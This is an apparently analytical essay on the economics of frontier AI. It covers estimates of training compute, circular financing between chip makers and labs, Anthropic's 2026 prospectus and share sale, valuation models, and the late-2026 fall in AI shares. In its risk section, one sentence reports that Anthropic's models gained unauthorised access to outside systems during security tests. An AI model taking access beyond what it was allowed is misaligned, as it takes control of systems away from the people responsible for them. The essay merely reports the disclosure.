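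Microsoft also disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion that business customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future. Investors thus learned from Microsoft the rough size of OpenAI's largest bills, but not how much was due each year, which matters more for whether OpenAI can pay.

Zhipu AI and MiniMax, the Chinese labs whose shares fell after Kimi K3, had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and a loss of 2.96 billion yuan. Computing fees made up most of its research spending. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million. Most of that loss came from a rise in the accounting value of shares that investors already held. Without this and similar items, the loss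 was $186 million.

These accounts confirm that a lab can grow quickly and still spend several times its revenue. They are a poor guide to how much OpenAI spends on each customer, because OpenAI had more revenue in two days of the third quarter than Zhipu had in all of 2024, and a lab as small as Zhipu has to spread its training costs over far fewer customers.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

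Researchers measure training compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications (FLOPs). Epoch AI has two main ways of estimating the total.

1. **From the model's size.** Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.
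2. **From the chips.** Operations = number of chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually reaches, often between 30% and 40%, because chips spend time waiting for data.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 for outsiders to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training took 30.8 million GPU-hours on chips with a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a utilisation of 35%, the second method also gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. An outsider who didn't know the utilisation and guessed 50% would get 5.5 × 10²⁵.

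Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how many chips were used to train it. They estimate its training compute from leaks, from the price and speed of the service, or from benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores took about the same amount of compute. Sometimes Epoch AI makes no estimate, so Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, left out OpenAI's o1 and many other top models.

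Benchmark scores have become a worse guide to pretraining compute as labs have changed how they train. Pretraining, the first stage, once took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Labs now put much more work into later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Someone who inferred pretraining compute from those scores would wrongly conclude that it had grown.

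### Kaplan's correction

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included data on how well the company's models predict text. He released the data to help labs agree on limits to the pace of AI development, but it was also relevant to investors in chip makers. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high.

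Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of the models were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Labs usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold covers later stages of training as well as pretraining, so differences in which stages outsiders counted don't fully explain the gap between their estimates and Anthropic's statement.

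Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, revised an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The operation counts in this table follow from Nesov's other numbers and the first of Epoch AI's formulas.

| | Before Kaplan's statement | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
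| Operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 chips needed | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

The estimated number of operations fell by three quarters, but the estimated number of chips fell only by half, because Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained with longer, more precise numbers than first assumed. A chip processes these about half as fast. This is still guesswork, and the true number of chips could be quite different. "Most" models also does not mean all of them, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

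The correction also may not apply to other labs. McCandlish, who has no access to competitors' data, thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than they do. If so, estimates for OpenAI or Google could be accurate even though those for Claude were not.

### What the error does to forecasts of chip demand

An investor who overestimated the size of a training run should cut the forecast for chip sales by a much smaller proportion, or not at all. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the training runs behind their released models take up a fifth of that. If every one of those runs was half as large as the investor thought, world demand would be only 2.5% lower than the investor thought. If the investor already knew from sales figures how many chips the labs had, demand wouldn't be lower at all, because the labs must have used the other chips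 for something else, such as experiments or inference.

An error in estimating a model's training compute grows when analysts use the estimate to forecast growth. Suppose an analyst knows that a lab's best model took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024, and estimates that its 2026 model took 4 × 10²⁶. That is sixteen times as many, or growth of four times a year. If the 2026 model really took 10²⁶, growth was only two times a year. Projecting each trend to 2028 gives 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations in the first case and 4 × 10²⁶ in the second, so a fourfold error in 2026 becomes sixteenfold by 2028.

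The effect of this on a share price depends on how much of the price rests on the forecast. If a quarter of a chip maker's value came from expected sales for large training runs, and investors halved that part, the shares should fall by 12.5%. DeepSeek's R1 raised the same fear, but in both cases labs may spend what they save on larger models or more users. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

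Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If other labs did the same, analysts could forecast training and inference separately instead of guessing each one's share of the total.

### When a supplier pays its own customer

Some chip sales are hard to interpret even when the accounts are public, because the seller funded the purchase. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a lab in return for shares, and the lab might spend it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make.

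| Chip maker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash paid for the lab's shares | −$10 billion |
| Cash received for chips | +$10 billion |
| Cash spent on making the chips | −$3 billion |
| Change in cash | −$3 billion |
| Reported profit on the chips | +$7 billion |

The chip maker has in effect swapped chips that cost it $3 billion for a stake in the lab. If the stake turns out to be worth $10 billion, the chip maker's reported profit of $7 billion was sound. If the lab fails, the chip maker writes off the stake and has lost $3 billion overall.

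Shareholders may overvalue the chip maker if they assume the sale will repeat. If they value the company at 30 times its yearly profit, the extra $7 billion adds $210 billion to its market value. But the lab can buy the same number of chips next year only if it finds paying customers or somebody invests again. The arrangement also makes the chip maker's shares more sensitive to news about AI models, because when a rival lab launches a better model, the chip maker may lose both future orders and part of its investment.

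The largest deals of this kind involve OpenAI. The companies announced the terms given here, except for Oracle's, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

| Deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, September 2025 | Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems using at least 10 gigawatts of power |
| Oracle, September 2025 | OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years |
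| Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of cloud services, and Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI |

Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips, so each company can report growth from what is partly the same money.

Announced totals can also be much less firm than they sound. Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI was a letter of intent that never became a contract, and in early 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead. In November 2025, Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030.

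Oracle's shares rose 36% on September 10, 2025, after it reported $455 billion in signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil. Oracle had named OpenAI among its new cloud customers but had not disclosed how much of the total came from it. The Wall Street Journal reported later that day that OpenAI accounted for most of the new business. An event study would record a large abnormal return, but part of that return depended on OpenAI's ability to pay, which outsiders could not check.

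### Borrowed money and the life of a chip

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That is about four times what they planned to invest in 2026. The total includes some items unrelated to AI and leases of up to 30 years, so the companies won't have to pay it all soon. But the build-out had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in.

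Some of the borrowing doesn't appear among the companies' own debts. In October 2025, Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the company and Meta owns the rest. Investors lent money to the new company, and Meta rents the site on an initial lease of only four years. Meta's balance sheet therefore leaves out most of the debt, but Meta has guaranteed to cover part of the investors' loss if it moves out and the site has fallen in value.

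Reported profits also depend on how long companies assume their chips will last. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips and earns $40 billion a year from them before deducting their cost. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $16.7 billion a year and reports a profit of $23.3 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, it reports a profit of only $6.7 billion, even though the cash it spends and receives is the same.

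Companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so fast, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued that the large cloud companies were assuming lives that were far too long and would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia answered that its customers assume four to six years based on experience, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still heavily used. A model announcement can change how long chips stay useful. A more efficient model may let old chips do useful work for longer, but a model that runs well only on the latest chips makes older ones obsolete sooner.

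The Bank of England warned about this kind of financing in November 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

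In a November 2025 note to analysts, Nvidia denied that it relied on financing its customers to grow. Its investments that year were about 3% of its revenue, and it argued that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from others. Its later $30 billion stake in OpenAI was much larger, but still only about 9% of a year's revenue at its early-2026 pace. There is also independent evidence of demand. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which is hard to explain if labs were ordering chips only because suppliers paid for them.

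OpenAI's figures partly support this defence. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were $20.9 billion and customers covered 48% of them. OpenAI relied on investors for much of the rest, and some of the largest investors were also its suppliers.

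## Anthropic's prospectus and the pricing of its shares

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, and investors could finally compare their guesses about a leading US lab with its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) included financial results through June 30. Amendments on November 2 and 10 added third-quarter results, the company's total compute commitments and a price range for the shares.

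### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. The revenue and operating results below are from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction.

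| Anthropic in 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 11% |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the whole first half but a profit of $974 million for the second quarter alone, so some reports gave a loss and others a profit. The adjusted margin excludes shares given to staff and non-cash charitable contributions. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives this margin for the first two quarters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's figure for the third.

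Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, blames the slowdown on competition from OpenAI, a shortage of compute and customers who switched to cheaper open models. Investors had expected faster growth, and Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% on the revenue news.

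Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still well above OpenAI's $10.0 billion, partly because Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay through cloud companies, including the cloud companies' share. Nearly half of its revenue comes from these sales. Even if the cloud companies kept a third of those payments, Anthropic would have about $14 billion left.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). These costs equaled 71% of revenue in the first quarter and 48% in the second, down from more than 100% at the end of 2025.

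These costs include training, so they don't show what it costs to serve a customer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing. The total, $12.1 billion, is more than Franzen's figure for compute alone but matches Franzen's figures for compute and staff combined, so the research figure probably includes salaries. If so, serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and almost three quarters of the compute went to research.

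That split matters when a rival launches a cheaper model. Suppose Anthropic had been forced to halve its prices in the first half, with no increase in Claude usage. Its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, enough to cover the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers but less than half of its $17 billion in operating expenses. Anthropic could have kept selling at the lower price, but it would have needed investors' money to pay for the same research.

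Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, and the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital investments. It attributes some of the cash inflow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Most of the net loss came from a rise in Anthropic's value. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon alone invested $8.0 billion in such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

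Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion on a note that converts into 2% of its shares. Those shares are worth $1 billion when the lab is worth $50 billion, and $18 billion if its value rises to $900 billion. The lab's debt to the investor has then grown by $17 billion, so it reports a loss of that amount, although it has paid nothing. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company.

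Changes in the value of notes and similar instruments account for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. These charges and the operating loss of $0.69 billion total $81.8 billion, about $1 billion more than the net loss. Interest on the company's large cash balance may explain the difference.

Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, subtracted $72 billion from Anthropic's net loss and called the remaining $8 billion an operating loss, but the actual operating loss was about a twelfth of that. Mowshowitz considers the convertible notes already converted in practice. If so, a further rise in Anthropic's value wouldn't produce another loss on them.

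### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Before the filing, InterCapital could count only about $145 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments, because some announcements gave no price. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic described its deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom in gigawatts of capacity.

The October filing described the large contracts but left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own totals and counted different things. The figures below come from the reports already mentioned and from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*; Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*; and EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*.

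| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | The minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity | Sean |
| $441 billion | The 70% that Anthropic can't cancel of seven contracts worth $630 billion | Tully |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing only; leases of chips raise it to as much as $750 billion | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
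| About $800 billion | A rough total for all commitments | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 2 for purchases and leases | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same total on November 10 | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the most complete, but Anthropic will pay it over almost twenty years. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

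Even the first year's bill is larger than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of $67.8 billion, which is four times its third-quarter revenue. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a lab has to order compute years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Because it had ordered too little, Anthropic had to pay a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter.

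The commitments were also news about Anthropic's suppliers. Shares of Broadcom, which may provide $42 billion of financing, rose 3% on the day of the filing. But chip makers' shares often move that much without news, and investors already knew that Broadcom worked with Anthropic.

### How close the estimates were

| | Before the filing | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
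| Compute per dollar of revenue, first quarter | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue, second quarter | $0.56 | $0.48 |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million | $974 million |
| Revenue in 2026 | $35 billion to $44 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Net revenue retention | 140% | About 900% |
| Profit, third quarter | Over $1 billion | −$567 million |

The first estimate comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructed the accounts from public reports in June. The next five come from Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic*, a research note that the data company PitchBook published the same month. The last is the headline forecast in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, by Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis builds its estimates from the bottom up by product, price tier and type of customer.

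The first-quarter estimates were very accurate, but they were based on figures the press had already reported, so they are weak evidence of how well outsiders can work out a lab's finances. The forecasts were less accurate, and PitchBook's were mostly too cautious. Rolfes counted all revenue left after compute costs as gross margin, which gave 44% for the second quarter. The filed figures give 52% on the same definition. Rolfes also understood the $559 million profit to exclude the cost of shares given to staff. The comparable figure in the filing is about $2.2 billion.

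PitchBook's largest error was in its estimate of net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier. Rolfes expected Anthropic's customers to spend 1.4 times as much, but they spent about nine times as much. Anyone relying on that estimate would have had to assume a very large number of new customers to explain Anthropic's growth, which came mainly from existing ones.

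SemiAnalysis's figure for Anthropic's third-quarter profit was roughly right if it meant adjusted profit, but off by more than $1.5 billion if it meant profit under standard accounting rules. Anthropic had an operating loss under those rules and a profit of about $1.9 billion after the usual adjustments.

The $47 billion run-rate that Anthropic reported in May is also consistent with its quarterly revenue. It implies $3.9 billion a month, close to the second quarter's average of $3.85 billion. The method worked here because the month it was based on was typical of the quarter.

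SemiAnalysis and PitchBook both sell research to investors, so they have a reason to advertise their successes. In the same July article, Brookhart and colleagues cited a Wall Street Journal report as confirmation of their model's accuracy and described Anthropic as a possible "first $6T company".

### The share sale

In August, six of Anthropic's backers expected the company to list at $2 trillion, or 43 times its last disclosed run-rate, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). The November 10 amendment gave a much lower price range of $70 to $78 a share. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the final price at $83, above the range, and offered 980 million shares. Existing shareholders were selling only 24 million, so nearly all the money went to the company. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had also bought the 147 million extra shares they were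 entitled to, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Some of that money will return to them as payment for compute.

It is surprisingly hard to say what $83 a share made the company worth. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 13.1 billion shares in the filing, or 15.9 billion with employees' options and stock units. Adding the 302 million shares by which Anthropic later enlarged the sale gives these values:

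- $1.11 trillion, counting only existing shares
- $1.35 trillion, counting options and stock units as well

Other reports imply even more shares. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range, which would require about 18 billion shares. At $83 each, that many shares would be worth about $1.5 trillion.

On the middle figure, investors paid about 20 times annualized third-quarter revenue. They had paid about the same multiple in May, when a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion and its run-rate revenue was $47 billion. The valuation rose roughly in line with sales over those six months, so investors don't seem to have become much more optimistic about the value of each dollar of sales.

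Trading began on Thursday, November 19, during a wider fall in AI shares. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*, puts the early peak at $111.50. On Friday the shares fell 8.5% to $88.91, still 7% above the offer price.

The first-day gain is weak evidence that investors had learned something good. Banks often price new shares a little low so that they sell, and Anthropic's sale covered only about 8% of its existing shares. When many people want a small supply, the keenest buyers set the price. Anthropic's value, counting options, fell by about $425 billion between the high and Friday's price, although the accounts investors were using to value the company had not changed.

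### What revenue would justify the price

Investors at $83 were paying mostly for profits that Anthropic hadn't yet earned. To see how large those profits have to be, we can reverse the usual valuation by starting with the price. Rolfes did this in June for the $965 billion valuation, with a required return of 12% a year and growth of 3% a year after 2030. Ignoring any cash that Anthropic produces before 2030, a simple version is:

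value today = F × 1.03/(0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴ ≈ 7.27 × F

F is free cash flow in 2030, the cash left after all costs and investment. The first fraction converts it into a value at the end of 2030, and dividing by 1.12⁴ discounts that value over four years. To get a value of $965 billion, F has to be about $133 billion, which is within Rolfes's range of $120 billion to $135 billion. Rolfes assumed that a mature Anthropic with a gross margin of 40% to 50% would keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. Anthropic would therefore need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

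At $83 a share, which values Anthropic at $1.35 trillion, the same method requires free cash flow of $185 billion and revenue of about $530 billion to $620 billion. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third. From there, revenue would have to grow by 80% to 87% a year for four years to reach the required range.

The next table starts from that $50 billion and shows what a share is worth under different assumptions.

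| Yearly growth to 2030 | Revenue in 2030 | Value if 20% of revenue is free cash flow | Value if 30% | Value if 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $254 billion | $23 | $34 | $46 |
| 70% | $419 billion | $38 | $56 | $75 |
| 90% | $654 billion | $59 | $88 | $117 |

All of these growth rates are far below what Anthropic achieved in 2026, yet the values range from $23 to $117. At 90% growth, lowering the margin from 40% to 30% reduces the value from $117 to $88, which is almost exactly the difference between Thursday's high and Friday's price. Investors could have caused the whole swing by slightly changing their expectations for 2030.

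If the required return is 10% instead of 12%, every value in the table rises by 38%. Anthropic will have about $240 billion in cash after the sale. Treating that cash as a separate asset lowers the required free cash flow by almost a fifth, but the company needs much of it for compute.

Anthropic will probably need more compute as well. After the first twelve months, its compute commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If it keeps spending 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, that supports yearly revenue of about $240 billion, less than half of what it would need in 2030 to justify the share price. Anthropic would have to sign more compute contracts or earn more from the same chips.

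The simple method probably overstates the revenue Anthropic needs, because it assumes that growth drops to 3% immediately after 2030. Damodaran instead forecasts revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, which requires growth of only about 35% a year. This forecast gives Anthropic a value of $1.48 trillion, or about $91 a share on the count used here. Damodaran's figures for 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, according to 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

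The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at a small fraction of that, perhaps $144 billion, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026), published ten days before the filing. The firm calculated that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035.

Phalippou doubts that such models can value a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, and argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. Phalippou suggests that the difference between 3% and 3.5% long-run growth probably explains the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, but in the formula above, that change adds only 6%. Growth and margins over the next few years matter much more, and a prospectus does not contain those figures.

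### Risk and automated research

The accounts cover whole quarters, so investors still can't tell what a particular model earns or costs to run. The third-quarter results are also unaudited. Kaplan's statement in December was the first information about the size of Anthropic's training runs.

Shareholders also have limited power over how the company balances profit against its other aims. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. An investor who forecasts a 40% margin therefore has to assume that the people who control the company will pursue it.

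The risk section runs to about 94 pages. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. It also warned that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Nolan quotes the prospectus on a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society". Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Lawyers write risk sections to protect a company from lawsuits, and the warnings come without probabilities, so investors can't simply calculate how much the danger should lower the share price.

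Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In the November 2 amendment, it added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. The policy ties safety measures to what Anthropic's models can do.

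The disclosure is relevant to investors' AI timelines because a leading lab had told prospective shareholders, in a legal document, that AI might soon speed up its research dramatically. But Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet, so no event study can measure their reaction. The offer price came sixteen days later, after investors had also seen the third-quarter loss and the $900.9 billion of commitments. That price is consistent with a belief that Anthropic will grow very fast, but the calculation above requires only $530 billion to $620 billion of revenue in 2030, which one extremely successful company could earn in an otherwise ordinary economy.

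## The fall in AI shares in October and November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading during a steep fall in AI shares. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between their record high on October 6 and November 20, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 17.9% and the S&P 500 lost 11.6%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Reporters named many causes, but none was a new model. In the same weeks, labs released some of their strongest models, and a well-known group of forecasters brought forward its dates for powerful AI.

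### Record revenue and a halved share price

Nvidia published its quarterly results after trading closed on Tuesday, November 17. Revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and above the $109 billion that analysts expected, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reports. The company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, while analysts expected $125 billion. Its shares rose 2.7% early on Wednesday but closed 2.9% lower. They fell another 3.3% on Thursday and 14% on Friday.

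Bomey puts Nvidia's loss in market value at more than $2.5 trillion, which implies the company was worth about $5.3 trillion at its peak and $2.8 trillion on November 20. Its adjusted earnings for the quarter were $2.68 a share, or roughly $65 billion if it still had about 24.3 billion shares. At that rate, investors were paying about eleven times yearly earnings, down from twenty at the peak.

Nvidia's share price of eleven times earnings was very low for a company whose revenue had just doubled. On the same crude assumptions as in the DeepSeek example, it implies that investors' required return was about nine percentage points above the growth rate they expected, so anyone who wanted 10% a year must have expected growth of only about 1%. Either investors thought Nvidia's profits were near their peak, or they demanded a much higher return because the shares had become so risky.

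Prices recovered somewhat after November 20. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on December 4, about 7% below its high, and the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October 6 level. Nvidia recovered less. By November 28 it had lost 26% that month, on course for its worst month since April 2022 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation*, 2026), and it fell another 7.8% on December 4.

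### The causes that reporters named

| Cause | Main dates |
|---|---|
| Tighter credit, and doubts that spending on AI will pay off | From October; Axios was reporting declining confidence by October 15 |
| Votes for data-centre moratoriums (bans on new building) and Democratic victories that could bring more regulation | Elections on November 3 |
| Jensen Huang's departure as Nvidia's chief executive | Scandal on November 8, resignation within days, return on November 23 |
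| Inflation and higher interest rates | Federal Reserve minutes on November 18; inflation of 3.8% reported on November 25 |
| A reported inquiry into Nvidia's accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | November 20 |
| Nvidia chips reaching China despite export controls | Scrutiny in November; Senate hearing on December 3 |

Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials have accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). Reuters attributed the report of an SEC inquiry to unnamed sources, and an inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

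Most of these causes came too late to explain the first half of Nvidia's fall. By November 25 the company had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its peak, but less than $1 trillion of that since the scandal broke, according to Bomey's *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (2026). So Nvidia lost over $1 trillion before investors had any reason to worry about Huang, and before the SEC report. The elections came only days before the scandal. The remaining explanations for October's fall are credit, interest rates, doubts about AI spending, and the news on October 8 that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year lower than investors had thought.

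Huang's return gives a rough check on how much the departure mattered. AI shares rallied when Nvidia reinstated its former chief executive, but by Wednesday, November 25, the rally was fading and Nvidia fell 3.9%. If losing Huang had caused most of the damage, getting Huang back should have repaired more of it. (It couldn't repair everything. That same Wednesday the ratings company S&P Global warned that it might downgrade Nvidia's debt, citing doubts about the board's independence and about how heavily the company relied on one person.)

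Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the fall than they first seem. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December, but Associated Press' *Wall Street sees its longest losing streak since June* (2026) notes that long-term yields had eased over the month before November 18. AI shares were falling over the same period. Borrowing could still have become harder for AI companies in particular, because lenders can demand a larger premium over the government's borrowing rate when they start to worry about being repaid.

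### AI progress in the same weeks

On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model capabilities, scoring nine points higher than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Only selected users had access to the model at the time.

Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test.

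A day later, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters now all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. Previously, the highest chance any of them had given it of arriving before 2029 was 50%. They also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

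If investors had adopted these forecasts, Nvidia's shares should probably have risen, since a lab that can automate its research would want to buy more chips. Higher interest rates could have outweighed the extra profits, but bond prices rule this out. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.10% on November 17 to 4.94% on November 30 and was 5.02% on December 4, whereas the model by Chow and colleagues predicts a rise of several percentage points for timelines this short.

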